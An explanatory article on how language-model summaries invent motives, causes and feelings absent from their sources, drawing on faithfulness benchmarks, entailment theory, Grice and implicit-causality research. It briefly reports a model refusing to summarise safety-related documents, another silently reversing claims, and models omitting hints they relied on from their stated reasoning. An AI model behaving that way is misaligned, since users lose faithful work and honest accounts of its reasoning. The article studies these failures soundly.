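# How language models invent plausible reasons and intentions absent from their sources

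## What does it mean for a summary to invent a reason?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of human writing to generate text by predicting the next word. People use these models to summarize source texts such as news articles, chat threads, patient files and interview transcripts. The summaries sometimes contain material with no basis in the source. This may be a simple error, such as a wrong date, or it may be an invented reason, which is a cause, motive or intention that the source neither contains nor entails. For example, the source may record only that something happened, while the summary adds why. The reason still counts as invented even if it later turns out to be true.

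Suppose the entire source reads, "Maria left the meeting at 3:10. The vote was held at 3:20. Daniel criticised her the next day," and a model summarises it as "Maria walked out to avoid the vote, and Daniel, angry, criticised her for dodging it."

The summary reads well, and a busy reader would probably accept it. Only Maria's departure before the vote and Daniel's criticism come from the source.

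| Words in the summary | What they add | Gap type | What else fits the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "walked out" | manner: a pointed, deliberate exit | agency | an urgent phone call took her out of the room |
| "to avoid the vote" | purpose | motive | she had a train to catch |
| "angry" | feeling | feeling | Daniel was calm, or disappointed |
| "for dodging it" | reason for the criticism | cause | Daniel disliked the figures in her report |

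The additions depend on one another. Daniel can criticise Maria for dodging the vote only if she dodged it, so if an editor deletes "to avoid the vote", the word "dodging" still implies that motive. It is easy to write a summary without these additions: "Maria left the meeting ten minutes before the vote, and Daniel criticised her the next day." Readers may still connect the two events, but they would be inferring the connection themselves.

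### Seven kinds of gap

A gap is something the source leaves open that a reader may want to know. The example has four types of gap: cause, motive, agency and feeling. A cause is whatever made an event happen, whether the event is a flood or a quarrel. A motive is what a person hoped to bring about. Agency is whether somebody did the thing at all, and did it on purpose. "The glass broke" leaves agency open, "Daniel broke the glass" establishes that he did it, and "Daniel smashed the glass" strongly suggests that he meant to. Feelings are the easiest to add, because one adverb is enough. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from machine translation, in which a Chinese sentence about Michael going to the bookstore on Thursday becomes "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend."

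The friend belongs to a fifth type, relationship. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examined summaries of everyday chats, including some by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In one chat, Greg asks Betsy to pick up Johnny, and kindergarten comes up; the summary refers to "their son Johnny". In another, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and a model's summary describes Peyton as "their daughter". Couples also call each other honey, so the second guess is much weaker than the first. The paper calls such additions circumstantial inferences, meaning that indirect evidence in the source suggests them but the source doesn't state them.

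The remaining types are identity (a person's full name, office or role) and background fact (something about the wider setting, such as the year of an election). Unlike the others, these are details that someone can usually look up.

Published lists of summary errors classify invented reasons differently. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which sorts the unsupported passages that automatic detectors missed, groups added purposes and causal explanations with added attributes and procedural steps as "unsupported detail". *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which covers summaries of financial texts, has separate categories for invented links between cause and effect ("causal fabrication") and for "unsupported inference". The guidelines of *LongNovel* (2026), for summaries of novels, do not count any added cause as an error. Researchers have not agreed on how much inference a summary may contain, so a hallucination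 rate under one of these schemes is a poor guide to the rate under another.

### One word at a time

A model does not first settle what happened in the meeting and then put it into words. It takes in the source and the instruction, and computes a probability for every word that could come first. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole summary with words $w_1$ to $w_n$, given a source $S$, is the product of the steps:

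$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid S, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

After "Maria walked out", a model could write a full stop or "to". If it writes "to", English grammar almost requires a purpose or a destination next, and the only thing nearby in the source is a vote ten minutes later. The basic procedure doesn't check the sentence against the evidence as the model writes it, though a user can ask the model to check its draft afterwards.

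Next-word probabilities also favour typical continuations. In *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) measured this on nine openly available models, using sentences such as one about Mary digging a hole with either a shovel or a fork. "Fork" was more probable after the text called Mary a surprising person than after it called her boring, but it was still less probable than "shovel". Human readers, by contrast, can find the unusual word easier to process in such a context. The experiment did not involve summaries, but the same tendency plausibly affects them. If a source says that someone left just before a vote, a model may add that they left to avoid it, because that is the typical reason.

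Computing a word's probability with and without the source can help show where the word comes from. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, did this for names, dates and numbers, assuming that the source should do little to raise the probability of an erroneous one. Motives would be harder to test this way. The mention of a vote at 3:20 surely makes "to avoid the vote" more probable, but it doesn't support the claim that Maria wanted to avoid it.

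### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

A text supports a statement if it entails it, which in logic means that the statement must be true whenever the text is. A text contradicts a statement if the two cannot both be true, and is otherwise neutral towards it. The three sentences about Maria entail that she left before the vote and contradict the statement that she left after it. They are neutral on whether she left to avoid the vote. Less obviously, they are also neutral on whether she missed it, since she had ten minutes to come back.

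In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) turned these three relations into a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs. They showed workers the caption of a photograph and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, their example of a neutral sentence, one that might be true, was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," which invents a purpose for the running.

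The workers wrote many more of them. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that purpose clauses were a sign of a neutral sentence. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker had her selling them "to help provide for her family". In a later dataset of the same design, "because" was among the words most closely tied to the neutral label. Such habits were so regular that a simple classifier which never saw the captions picked the right label for 67% of the pairs in the original dataset, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, the sample about the puppies probably primed the workers, so the pattern does not measure how people write without prompting, but it suggests that adding a purpose is an easy way to write a plausible but unsupported sentence.

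People also agree less about neutral than about entailment or contradiction. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Bowman and colleagues' annotators reached 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. One caption described a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella, and the new sentence described her as happy and the costume as a fairy costume. Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

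For summaries, the source takes the place of the caption. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) write $D$ for the source, $E$ for outside knowledge and $s$ for a sentence of the summary. The sentence contradicts the source if $D \vDash \neg s$, where $\vDash$ means "entails". It is fabricated if $D$ entails neither $s$ nor $\neg s$, and $D$ and $E$ together do not entail $s$. Maria's motive is fabricated because the source does not entail it, even when combined with outside knowledge. By their count, about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful.

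### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers call unsupported content in a summary a hallucination, and they distinguish two kinds. The distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which counts any run of words that the source does not support as a hallucination, except for paraphrases and whatever a reader can infer from the source. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. One article in the study covered Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival, but one system's summary called him "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from elsewhere, such as the year 2016, which the article never gave.

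Ji and colleagues restated the two categories in logical terms, and their wording is now the usual one. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones are neither supported nor contradicted by it. The change in wording makes no difference for most errors, but it does for invented reasons. "Maria left to avoid the vote" uses only material from the source, her departure and the vote, so somebody could argue that it is intrinsic under the older definition. But the source neither supports nor contradicts the link between the two, so the sentence is extrinsic under the usual wording. Most invented reasons are extrinsic too, because they fill gaps in the source.

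The exception is when the source already gives a reason. If the source began "Maria left the meeting at 3:10 to catch her train" and the summary still attributed her departure to the vote, the summary would be replacing one reason with another, which is an intrinsic error. A strict logician could object that people often have two motives at once. But even if Maria did, the summary would distort the source by omitting the train and giving the vote as her reason.

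Maynez and colleagues found far more extrinsic errors than intrinsic ones. They had three annotators judge each one-sentence summary that four systems produced for 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 63% to 72% of summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, and 17% to 20% contained an intrinsic one. The systems were small by present standards, and the dataset contributed to the problem, because 73% of the journalist-written sentences used as training examples also had extrinsic content. The researchers did not count invented reasons separately.

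Newer papers may define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently, so it helps to check which definitions they use. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures extrinsic hallucination against a model's training data and counts unsupported additions to an input text as intrinsic. Under this scheme, Maria's invented motive moves from extrinsic to intrinsic.

### Faithful and factual

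A summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true. A summary can be one without the other. In an example from Cao and colleagues, an article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but a model's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The office and first name are correct, but neither is in the article.

Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and similar items in 800 summaries. They found that 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. Maynez and colleagues had earlier found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Cao and colleagues judged single items from a stronger model, while the earlier study judged whole summaries and failed any that contained a false detail.

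Invented reasons fit poorly with either way of counting. Anyone can look up who presided over the European Commission, but Maria may be the only authority on her own motive. If she confirms next week that she was avoiding the vote, we will know that the summary was factual, but it will still be unfaithful because the model was guessing when it wrote it.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters gave the human summaries higher marks for faithfulness. The paper also argues that checking summaries against the source alone is unfair to people, because they more often add outside material deliberately, as context, while models more often fabricate it. Checking against outside facts as well is a sensible remedy for names and dates, but it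 does little for motives, which are seldom on record anywhere.

When a source is wrong, a summary should repeat the error, which makes it faithful but not factual. Models do not always do this. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models treat as true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 66.7% of the disagreeing documents faithfully, 32 percentage points below its rate for the agreeing ones. On safety-related topics, it mostly failed by refusing. One version of the open model Tulu-3 reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of such documents. This is the opposite of inventing a reason, since it alters content that is present, but it shows why truth is a poor test of whether a summary is faithful.

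### Two neighbouring problems

In everyday use, "hallucination" mostly means a false statement about the world, such as naming the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) write in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that the word shifted towards this meaning as models improved. They imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. Researchers who work on summaries would mark this as an error, but those who work on general questions would not. They propose that every test should declare its reference, the body of truth used to check each claim. For a summary, the reference is the source. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. If the three sentences about Maria are only what somebody happened to note down, the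 claim about her motive is unknown. It could count as false only if we assume that the sentences are a complete account, which real notes and files rarely are.

Another related area of research examines whether models accurately report their own reasoning. There, "faithful" has a different sense and describes an explanation that matches the process that produced the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews experiments in which models relied on a hidden hint to answer a question and then left the hint out of their written reasoning. This research is about the reasons models give for their own answers, not the reasons in a summary, which concern Maria and Daniel. A reader can test the summary using only the three sentences. But if a user asks the model why it wrote "to avoid the vote" and it replies that the timing suggested as much, testing that reply takes experiments on the model,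 such as changing the times in the source and seeing whether the motive disappears.

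## Where does fair inference end and invention begin?

A summary with no inference would be little more than a list of quotations. Even the plain version of the Maria example, "Maria left the meeting ten minutes before the vote", goes slightly beyond its source, which gives two clock times rather than the interval between them. Readers accept that inference, but most would object if the summary said Maria had resigned. Careful annotators disagree about some additions between these extremes, partly because they know different things and partly because their instructions rarely specify how much of that knowledge they may use.

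### VeriGray's definitions

Ding and colleagues built the VeriGray dataset for this middle ground. Their definition of a fabricated sentence, given above, is part of a scheme that sorts each sentence $s$ by what entails it: the source document $D$ alone, $D$ together with outside knowledge $E$, or neither. They assume $D$ and $E$ do not contradict each other. $E$ contains only facts about the world. They treat knowledge of the language as part of every document, including vocabulary, grammar and pragmatics (what people convey by using certain words in a certain context).

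| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, and every event, relation and state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | "Daniel criticised Maria" |
| Implicitly supported | $D \vDash s$, but something in $s$ has no such equivalent | "Maria left ten minutes before the vote" |
| Out-dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $D \cup E \vDash s$ | "Maria, the club's treasurer, left at 3:10", if the club's website lists her as treasurer |
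| Fabricated | $D$ entails neither $s$ nor $\neg s$, and $D \cup E \nvDash s$ | "Maria left to avoid the vote" |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | "Maria left after the vote" |

The out-dependent label is the main novelty. One document in the dataset reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and in a model's summary he wins the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would accept the sentence, while one who doesn't would find no support for it in the document. Both would be doing their job properly, so Ding and colleagues gave sentences that depend on outside knowledge their own label. They also have a label for sentences without factual content, and call a sentence ambiguous if it has several readings that would get different labels.

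Three of the four additions about Maria and Daniel are clearly fabricated: her motive, his anger and his reason for criticising her. The fourth, "walked out", is ambiguous on its own, because it can mean that she left the room, which the source supports, or that she left in protest, which it does not. But VeriGray labels whole sentences, so "Maria walked out to avoid the vote, and Daniel, angry, criticised her for dodging it" would get the single label "fabricated", even though her departure and his criticism are both in the source.

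A sentence's label can also change without any change to the source. Ding and colleagues required annotators to cite a reliable web page for every out-dependent sentence. If Maria told a newspaper that she had left to avoid the vote, annotators would presumably relabel that motive from fabricated to out-dependent.

The dataset contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The source supported 61% of the sentences explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 12% were fabricated, 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was unfaithful in 32% of its sentences, compared with 6% for GPT-5 and 3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5 also tied for the highest proportion of out-dependent and ambiguous sentences, at 16%. Counting those as errors too would raise its rate to about 22%, with most of the total coming from these two categories rather than from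 fabrication. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are most useful for showing how much a model's error rate depends on the definition of an error.

### "Benign" and "questionable"

VeriGray's documents come from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset with a looser labelling scheme. FaithBench's 11 annotators marked suspect passages in 660 summaries by ten models. They labelled a clear hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supported it well enough for a reader to accept or even welcome it, and "unwanted" otherwise. A passage was "questionable" if people might disagree about how to classify it.

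The annotators agreed fairly well as long as the comparison was between clean summaries and unwanted hallucinations, with an agreement score of 0.748. With "questionable" as a third option and benign cases counted as clean, the score fell to 0.58. The choice of labels also changed the ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but tied for seventh when all three labels did, because in 21% of its summaries the worst problem was a benign addition. (These figures describe only difficult cases. Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

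The benign label is a poor fit for invented reasons because it depends on what a reader finds acceptable, and a plausible motive is acceptable almost by definition. A more believable invention is therefore more likely to pass as benign. For example, common sense loosely supports "to avoid the vote", since people sometimes leave meetings for that reason.

Ding and colleagues found the two labels too subjective to apply consistently, and one of their examples shows how an invented link can get past annotators. On the day Nicklaus hit a hole-in-one, the players together hit five, which equalled a record from 2002. A model's summary said Camilo Villegas had tied the record with his own two. Of the four FaithBench annotators who judged the sentence, one called it benign and two called it questionable. As with Maria's motive, the model had invented only the connection, and Ding and colleagues relabelled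 the sentence as fabricated because the record had nothing to do with Villegas's two shots in particular.

### Sentences with two right answers

Another response is to accept that some sentences have no single correct label. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call a summary sentence ambiguous if it has several correct interpretations that lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness. They drew up 16 types of ambiguity, and professional linguists applied them to 770 summary sentences from MeetingBank, a collection of meeting transcripts. The linguists and two experts who reviewed their work found 131 ambiguous sentences (17%). Roughly 38 of those (29%) were ambiguous because of implicit reasoning, meaning that the summary drew a conclusion nobody could trace directly to the source.

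Their guidelines illustrate three main forms of such reasoning with made-up cases:

- In a deduction, all the premises come from the source. A town announces a street festival for 2 and 3 February, and the summary says that some streets will be closed on those days.
- A common-sense inference adds a premise that most people would accept. The festival expects 50,000 visitors, and the summary says that it will significantly boost local business.
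- A value-based inference adds a moral or social judgement. A chief executive calls a rival's phone "a glorified paperweight", some of the audience gasp and others chuckle, and the summary says that many people considered the remark unprofessional.

Each inference on the list has less support than the one before. A street festival more or less requires closing the street. Visitors usually spend money, though they might crowd out regular customers. The source on the chief executive describes a few seconds of mixed reaction in one room, which the summary presents as settled public opinion.

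Maria's motive looks like a common-sense inference that combines the timing given in the source with the general knowledge that people dodge awkward votes. However, the taxonomy classes causal links that the source does not state as problems of context, a separate heading that accounted for 34% of the ambiguous sentences. Invented reasons could therefore fall under either heading, and neither percentage measures how common they are. The linguists also had difficulty agreeing on whether a sentence was ambiguous at all. Their agreement was about 0.40 before the experts stepped in and about 0.73 in the final data.

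So the same four words, "to avoid the vote", count as fabricated under VeriGray, arguably benign under FaithBench, and ambiguous under the MeetingBank taxonomy. The three groups of researchers disagree about how much being likely should count in an addition's favor, though they would probably agree about what the source contains.

### Likely is not the same as entailed

A reader who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket can infer the six victories from the text. Outside knowledge seldom settles a motive in this way. People who leave just before a vote may often want to avoid it, but Maria could still have left to catch a train. The probability of a motive $m$ given everything known, $P(m \mid D, E)$, can be as high as 80% or 90% even when $m$ does not follow from what is known ($D \cup E \nvDash m$).

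VeriGray's scheme has no place for this difference in degree. "Maria left to avoid the vote" and "Maria left to feed her parrot" are both fabricated, although most people would bet on the vote. An obvious remedy is to set a threshold and admit any addition that is, say, at least 80% likely to be true. For a single addition that may be reasonable. The trouble is that summaries rarely stop at one. If a summary contains five such additions and they are independent of one another, the probability that all five are true is

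$$0.8^5 = 0.32768 \approx 33\%$$

If a writer adds five inferences to a summary and is 80% sure of each, on average one will be false, and readers can't tell from the text which one. To be 80% sure that all five are true, the writer would need to be about 96% sure of each.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails for the linked additions about Maria and Daniel. If five additions are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true rises to 80%, with a 20% chance that all are false. If the errors instead overlap as little as possible, the chance that all are true drops to zero. Some indirect evidence suggests that independence is a fair approximation across sentences. Ding and colleagues found only a weak link between one sentence being unfaithful and the next being unfaithful, but they measured whether the source supported each sentence, not whether unsupported sentences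 happened to be true.

People seem to judge summaries more generously than most datasets do, which assume that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human annotators apply that rule. Five language models judged each sentence separately in four datasets, and the researchers compared the results with human verdicts on whole summaries. Under the strict rule, the human verdict should match the judgment of the worst sentence. On two of the datasets, it was closer to the average across sentences, whichever model did the judging, and on the other two this held for three of the five models. The researchers then reviewed a sample of summaries that people had approved although all five models objected to some sentence. Of the 78 disputed sentences, 61 were unfaithful. People would probably be as lenient toward a summary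 with four sound statements and one invented motive.

Adding a hedge, as in "Maria left, possibly to avoid the vote," makes the sentence hard to prove false, but still leaves the reader thinking about the vote rather than the train. Ding and colleagues instruct models acting as judges to allow a summary to be less certain than its source, but never more certain. That rule helps when the source gives a motive, but is of little use when the source gives none. Liu and colleagues, in their proposal for a unified definition of hallucination, insist that "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true". But they leave an unquantified "likely" outside their framework because nobody could show it to be false, and the same reasoning applies to "possibly".

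### The case for staying with the source

The strictest rules come from medicine. In *AgenticSum* (2026), a study of summaries of clinical notes, the instructions for spotting hallucinations require the note to support every statement explicitly and unambiguously. To reduce confirmation bias, they forbid relying on clinical knowledge, prior assumptions or plausible inference. Someone who knows what usually accompanies a disease can easily read it into a note that doesn't mention it.

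In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason to hold summaries strictly to their source, though they criticise such strictness in other tasks. They studied tests in which a model answers a general question and a judge compares the answer with a short reference. The judge can require the answer to be faithful to the reference or only factually correct, meaning that it does not contradict the reference or make a verifiable claim that is untrue. Requiring faithfulness rules out even true details that the reference lacks, which is absurd if the user just wanted to know something. In their experiments with 900 answers, most judges agreed better with human annotators when prompted to check factual correctness instead of faithfulness. The researchers exempt summarisation from their criticism because the source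 is usually the intended standard there.

Invented motives are another reason for the exemption. Valjakka and colleagues use "verifiable" to mean specific claims such as dates, names and numbers. The source doesn't contradict Maria's motive, and the motive is hardly such a claim, so the factual standard could allow it. Under the faithfulness standard, it at least counts as unsupported by the source.

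A rule requiring explicit support, read literally, excludes "ten minutes before the vote" as well as "to avoid the vote". It would also exclude about one sentence in eight in VeriGray, because those sentences were supported only implicitly. A model that followed the rule strictly might leave readers to connect the facts themselves, when they wanted a summary largely to have that done for them.

### The case for helping the reader

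In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) described conversation as a cooperative effort in which people expect each other to observe certain maxims. The first maxim of quantity is to be "as informative as is required" for the purpose at hand. Someone who asks for an account of a meeting probably wants to understand what happened, and a list of departures and votes may not be enough. On this view, a summary that leaves out an obvious connection between events is unhelpful, much like a colleague who answers every question with the minimum.

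But Grice has another maxim, under the heading of quality: do not say things "for which you lack adequate evidence". Grice saw that the two can clash, because a speaker sometimes can't be as informative as the listener needs without going beyond the evidence. A summariser faces this clash when the reader wants to know why Maria left and the notes don't say. The maxim of quantity explains why the summariser is tempted to supply a motive, but it doesn't justify doing so, because the reader's question adds no evidence. The summary can still be informative by stating that the notes give no reason.

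Grice's account also explains how readers reach conclusions that no sentence asserts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* retells his example of a driver who mentions being low on petrol and is told that there is a station around the corner. The reply does not entail that the station is open, but it would be pointless if the station were closed, so the driver reasonably assumes that it is open. The person replying can cancel this suggestion without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

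Cancelling works as a rough test for summaries. "Maria left ten minutes before the vote, for reasons the notes don't give" is consistent because it leaves any inference about her motive to the reader. "Maria left to avoid the vote, for reasons the notes don't give" contradicts itself because it has already stated a motive. Even the first version may make readers wonder about her motive by mentioning the ten minutes, since Grice observed that listeners who get more information than they need may look for some special point in it.

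This is a problem for VeriGray, because Ding and colleagues count pragmatic knowledge as part of the document. Suppose the note-taker recorded the two times as a hint. An annotator who noticed the hint could argue that the document does convey the motive, and that a summary stating it is faithful. The formal definitions don't settle this, because they only work if everyone agrees on what $D$ conveys.

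### Filling gaps on purpose

One defence of invention concerns archives whose gaps are themselves an injustice. Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American studies, has used storytelling to imagine the lives of enslaved people whom the surviving records barely mention, a method she calls critical fabulation. In her view, accepting only what the archive documents means accepting the choices of those who decided what to preserve. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) ask whether language models could help with this work. They want models to keep their guesses within what the evidence allows and to offer several possibilities for scholars to weigh, without presenting any as fact.

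The experiment used timelines for 156 little-known people from a collection of mostly unpublished Black writing. Models had to reconstruct one hidden event at a time from the rest of the timeline. A guess counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to the hidden event. A version of GPT-5 did best, with 59.7% correct, and most models scored below 50%.

Success depended heavily on the kind of event. On average, the models recovered 44.8% of events about someone's role, such as a job or an appointment, and 37.8% of events about something the person did. They recovered only 24.9% of "cognitive" events, which cover beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Sui and colleagues suggest that inner states are harder to reconstruct because nothing observable in the neighbouring events constrains them. These rates do not apply directly to summaries, because guessing a whole missing event is harder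 than guessing why a known event happened. Still, they suggest that the 80% in the calculation above is probably too high. If five guesses are each 25% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about one in a thousand.

The experiment also falls short of the ideal behind it. The basic prompt required one concise sentence with no commentary, which left no room for alternatives or doubts, and some versions included an instruction to commit confidently to "bold, creative inference". A historian who reads several labelled guesses beside the surviving documents is well placed to reject them, but someone who receives a single confident sentence is no better placed than the reader of any other summary with an invented reason.

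### Different rules for different uses

Much of the disagreement goes away once we know what the text will be used for. A strict source-only rule is right for records and for any summary people will act on without reading the original. If the summary of Maria's meeting goes into her personnel file, a later manager may treat "to avoid the vote" as an established fact, and she may never get the chance to mention her train. Deductions are still fair there if they follow from the source alone and a reader could retrace them.

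A digest of sports news can reasonably add an explanation of what a green jacket is. The addition helps newcomers, anyone can check it, and a mistake would do little harm. When a user asks a general question without supplying a source, true additions are often what the user wants.

Guesses about motives are useful mainly to investigators who have the source in front of them, such as a historian with a damaged archive or a journalist deciding whom to call next. They can treat "Maria may have wanted to avoid the vote" as a question to ask her. To do that, they need the guess to be labelled as one and kept separate from the account of what the source contains, ideally with one or two rival guesses beside it.

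## Which verbs make people and models expect a reason?

Of the four additions to the summary about Maria and Daniel, "for dodging it" may be the easiest to miss. People criticise each other for something, so a reader who learns that Daniel criticised Maria already expects to hear what she did. If the source had said only that he phoned her the next day, an added reason for the call would look more like a guess.

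Part of this difference comes from implicit causality, the tendency of some verbs to lead readers to attribute the cause of an event to one of its two participants. Catherine Garvey and Alfonso Caramazza described the effect in 1974, Brown and Fish studied it in 1983, and psychologists have since measured it in several languages.

### Which participant people hold responsible

Told that John frightened Mary, most people assume the reason is something about John, such as that he was wearing a mask. Told that Mary admired Peter, they assume it is something about Peter, such as that he danced well. Linguists therefore call "frighten" subject-biased and "admire" object-biased. In both cases, people place the cause with the person who provokes the feeling (the stimulus) rather than the person who has it (the experiencer).

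Verbs for things people do to each other can have a bias too. "Apologise" is subject-biased, since people mostly apologise for their own actions. "Criticise" and "congratulate" are object-biased. In *Towards a Formal Theory of Explanatory Biases in Discourse*, Solstad and Bott give the example of John congratulating Mary because she won.

The usual way to measure the bias is to have people finish a sentence. In a 2011 study by Evelyn Ferstl and colleagues, 96 people completed fragments such as "John praised Mary because", covering 305 English verbs. As Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard (2021), in *John praised Mary because he?*, explain, the researchers counted how many completions of each verb referred back to the subject ($S$) and how many to the object ($O$), and gave the verb a score:

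$$\text{bias}=100\times\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

The score ranges from 100, when every completion is about the subject, to −100, when every completion is about the object. If 10 completions of "Daniel criticised Maria because" were about Daniel and 90 were about Maria, the score would be −80.

A completion such as "because she had done well" reflects general knowledge about praise as well as the verb. Hartshorne and Snedeker (2013) reduced the influence of that knowledge by giving people sentences with a meaningless reason, such as "John praised Tim because he was a dax", and asking who the dax was.

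The bias also depends on whether the verb is followed by "because" or "and so". In *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs as a tool for benchmarking*, Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues (2025) report an earlier experiment by Solstad and Bott in which 52 people completed German sentences. After verbs like "admire", about 95% of the reasons introduced by "because" were about the object. But when the fragment ended in "and so", 78% of the consequences were about the subject, as in "Mary admired Peter and so she asked him to give a talk." Verbs like "fascinate" showed the reverse pattern. If these verbs simply made one person more prominent, the same person should have come up after both connectives.

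A sentence can go against these expectations and still make sense. "John criticised Mary because he was fed up" puts the cause in John, although "criticised" leads readers to expect it in Mary. In a 1977 experiment by Caramazza and colleagues, people took longer to say whom the pronoun referred to in such sentences, but they could still do it.

The bias affects which invented reason seems natural in a summary. Readers told only that Daniel criticised Maria will look for some fault in Maria. The source fits equally well with Daniel being tired, jealous or in the habit of criticising everybody, but those explanations come to mind less easily.

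### Whether people expect a reason at all

To test whether people give a reason without being told to, an experiment has to show them complete sentences, rather than fragments ending in "because", and let them write whatever comes next. Kehler, Kertz, Rohde and Elman ran such an experiment in 2008. About 60% of the continuations explained the event after implicit causality verbs, compared with about 24% after other verbs.

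How strongly a verb makes people expect a reason is separate from which participant they see as the cause. "Fascinate" and "admire" point to opposite participants, but in Solstad and Bott's German data, explanations made up 58% of continuations after verbs like "fascinate" and 60% after verbs like "admire". A verb's bias score therefore indicates where people look for a cause, but little about how much they want one.

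The 60% also varies with punctuation. When Kankowski and colleagues ended the sentences with a comma instead of a full stop, about 81% of people's continuations were explanations. A comma in German leads people to expect a subordinate clause, and explanations often take that form. The 24% after other verbs is not negligible either, since readers look for causal links in most texts.

Solstad and Bott explain both effects by proposing that these verbs leave an empty slot for an explanation. To understand "Mary fascinated Peter" fully, a reader needs to know what it was about Mary that fascinated him, which the sentence leaves out. The slot belongs to the stimulus, here Mary, so the explanation is usually about her. A consequence cannot fill this slot. When the sentence continues with "and so", people fall back on a more general expectation that the next event follows from the last one, and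 they say what Peter did as a result.

A slot is a gap that the wording makes readers notice. The source about Maria also leaves out many things that most readers will never notice are missing, such as what she was wearing.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the 60% and the 24% come from different verbs, which describe different events. Detesting someone might call for more explanation than babysitting them, whatever verb the writer used. A fairer test would keep the same verb and state the reason in the sentence. If the account is right, readers should expect a reason much less after "Daniel criticised Maria for the figures in her report" than after "Daniel criticised Maria."

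### Reasons that a sentence invites without stating

Sometimes the slot seems to get filled by material that has another job in the sentence. Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?*, use this pair:

- Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude.
- Melissa detests the children who live in La Jolla.

In "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude," the words after "who" identify which children she detests. Most readers will also infer that she detests them because they are arrogant and rude. If the description gave only where the children live, few would take that as her reason. Cohen and Kehler (2021) named this kind of inference conversational eliciture. It depends on the verb as well as the description. "Melissa babysits the children who are arrogant and rude" does not suggest that she babysits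 them because they are rude.

Eliciture differs from the inferences Grice described, which are needed to make sense of a reply. The driver has to assume that the petrol station is open, because otherwise the reply would be pointless. Readers don't need to infer a reason for Melissa's feelings in the same way. The sentence about La Jolla is acceptable without a reason, so the one about rude children would be too. Eliciture also differs from presupposition, in which a speaker takes something for granted instead of asserting it, because a sentence with a presupposition needs that extra content to work properly.

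Suppose a source contains the sentence about the rude children and a summary says, "Melissa detests the children because they are arrogant and rude." This fits the definition of an invented reason because the source doesn't entail it. Melissa might detest them because they broke her window. However, annotators who follow VeriGray in treating pragmatic knowledge as part of the document could call the summary supported.

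A summary can also introduce eliciture that was absent from the source. The source about Maria gives her departure and Daniel's criticism in separate sentences. To save space, a model might write, "Daniel criticised Maria, who had left before the vote." Every fact in that sentence is in the source, and an entailment checker would pass it, but readers will probably conclude that he criticised her for leaving. Kankowski and colleagues treat a similar sentence, "Peter admired Mary, who was very good at chess", as giving an explanation.

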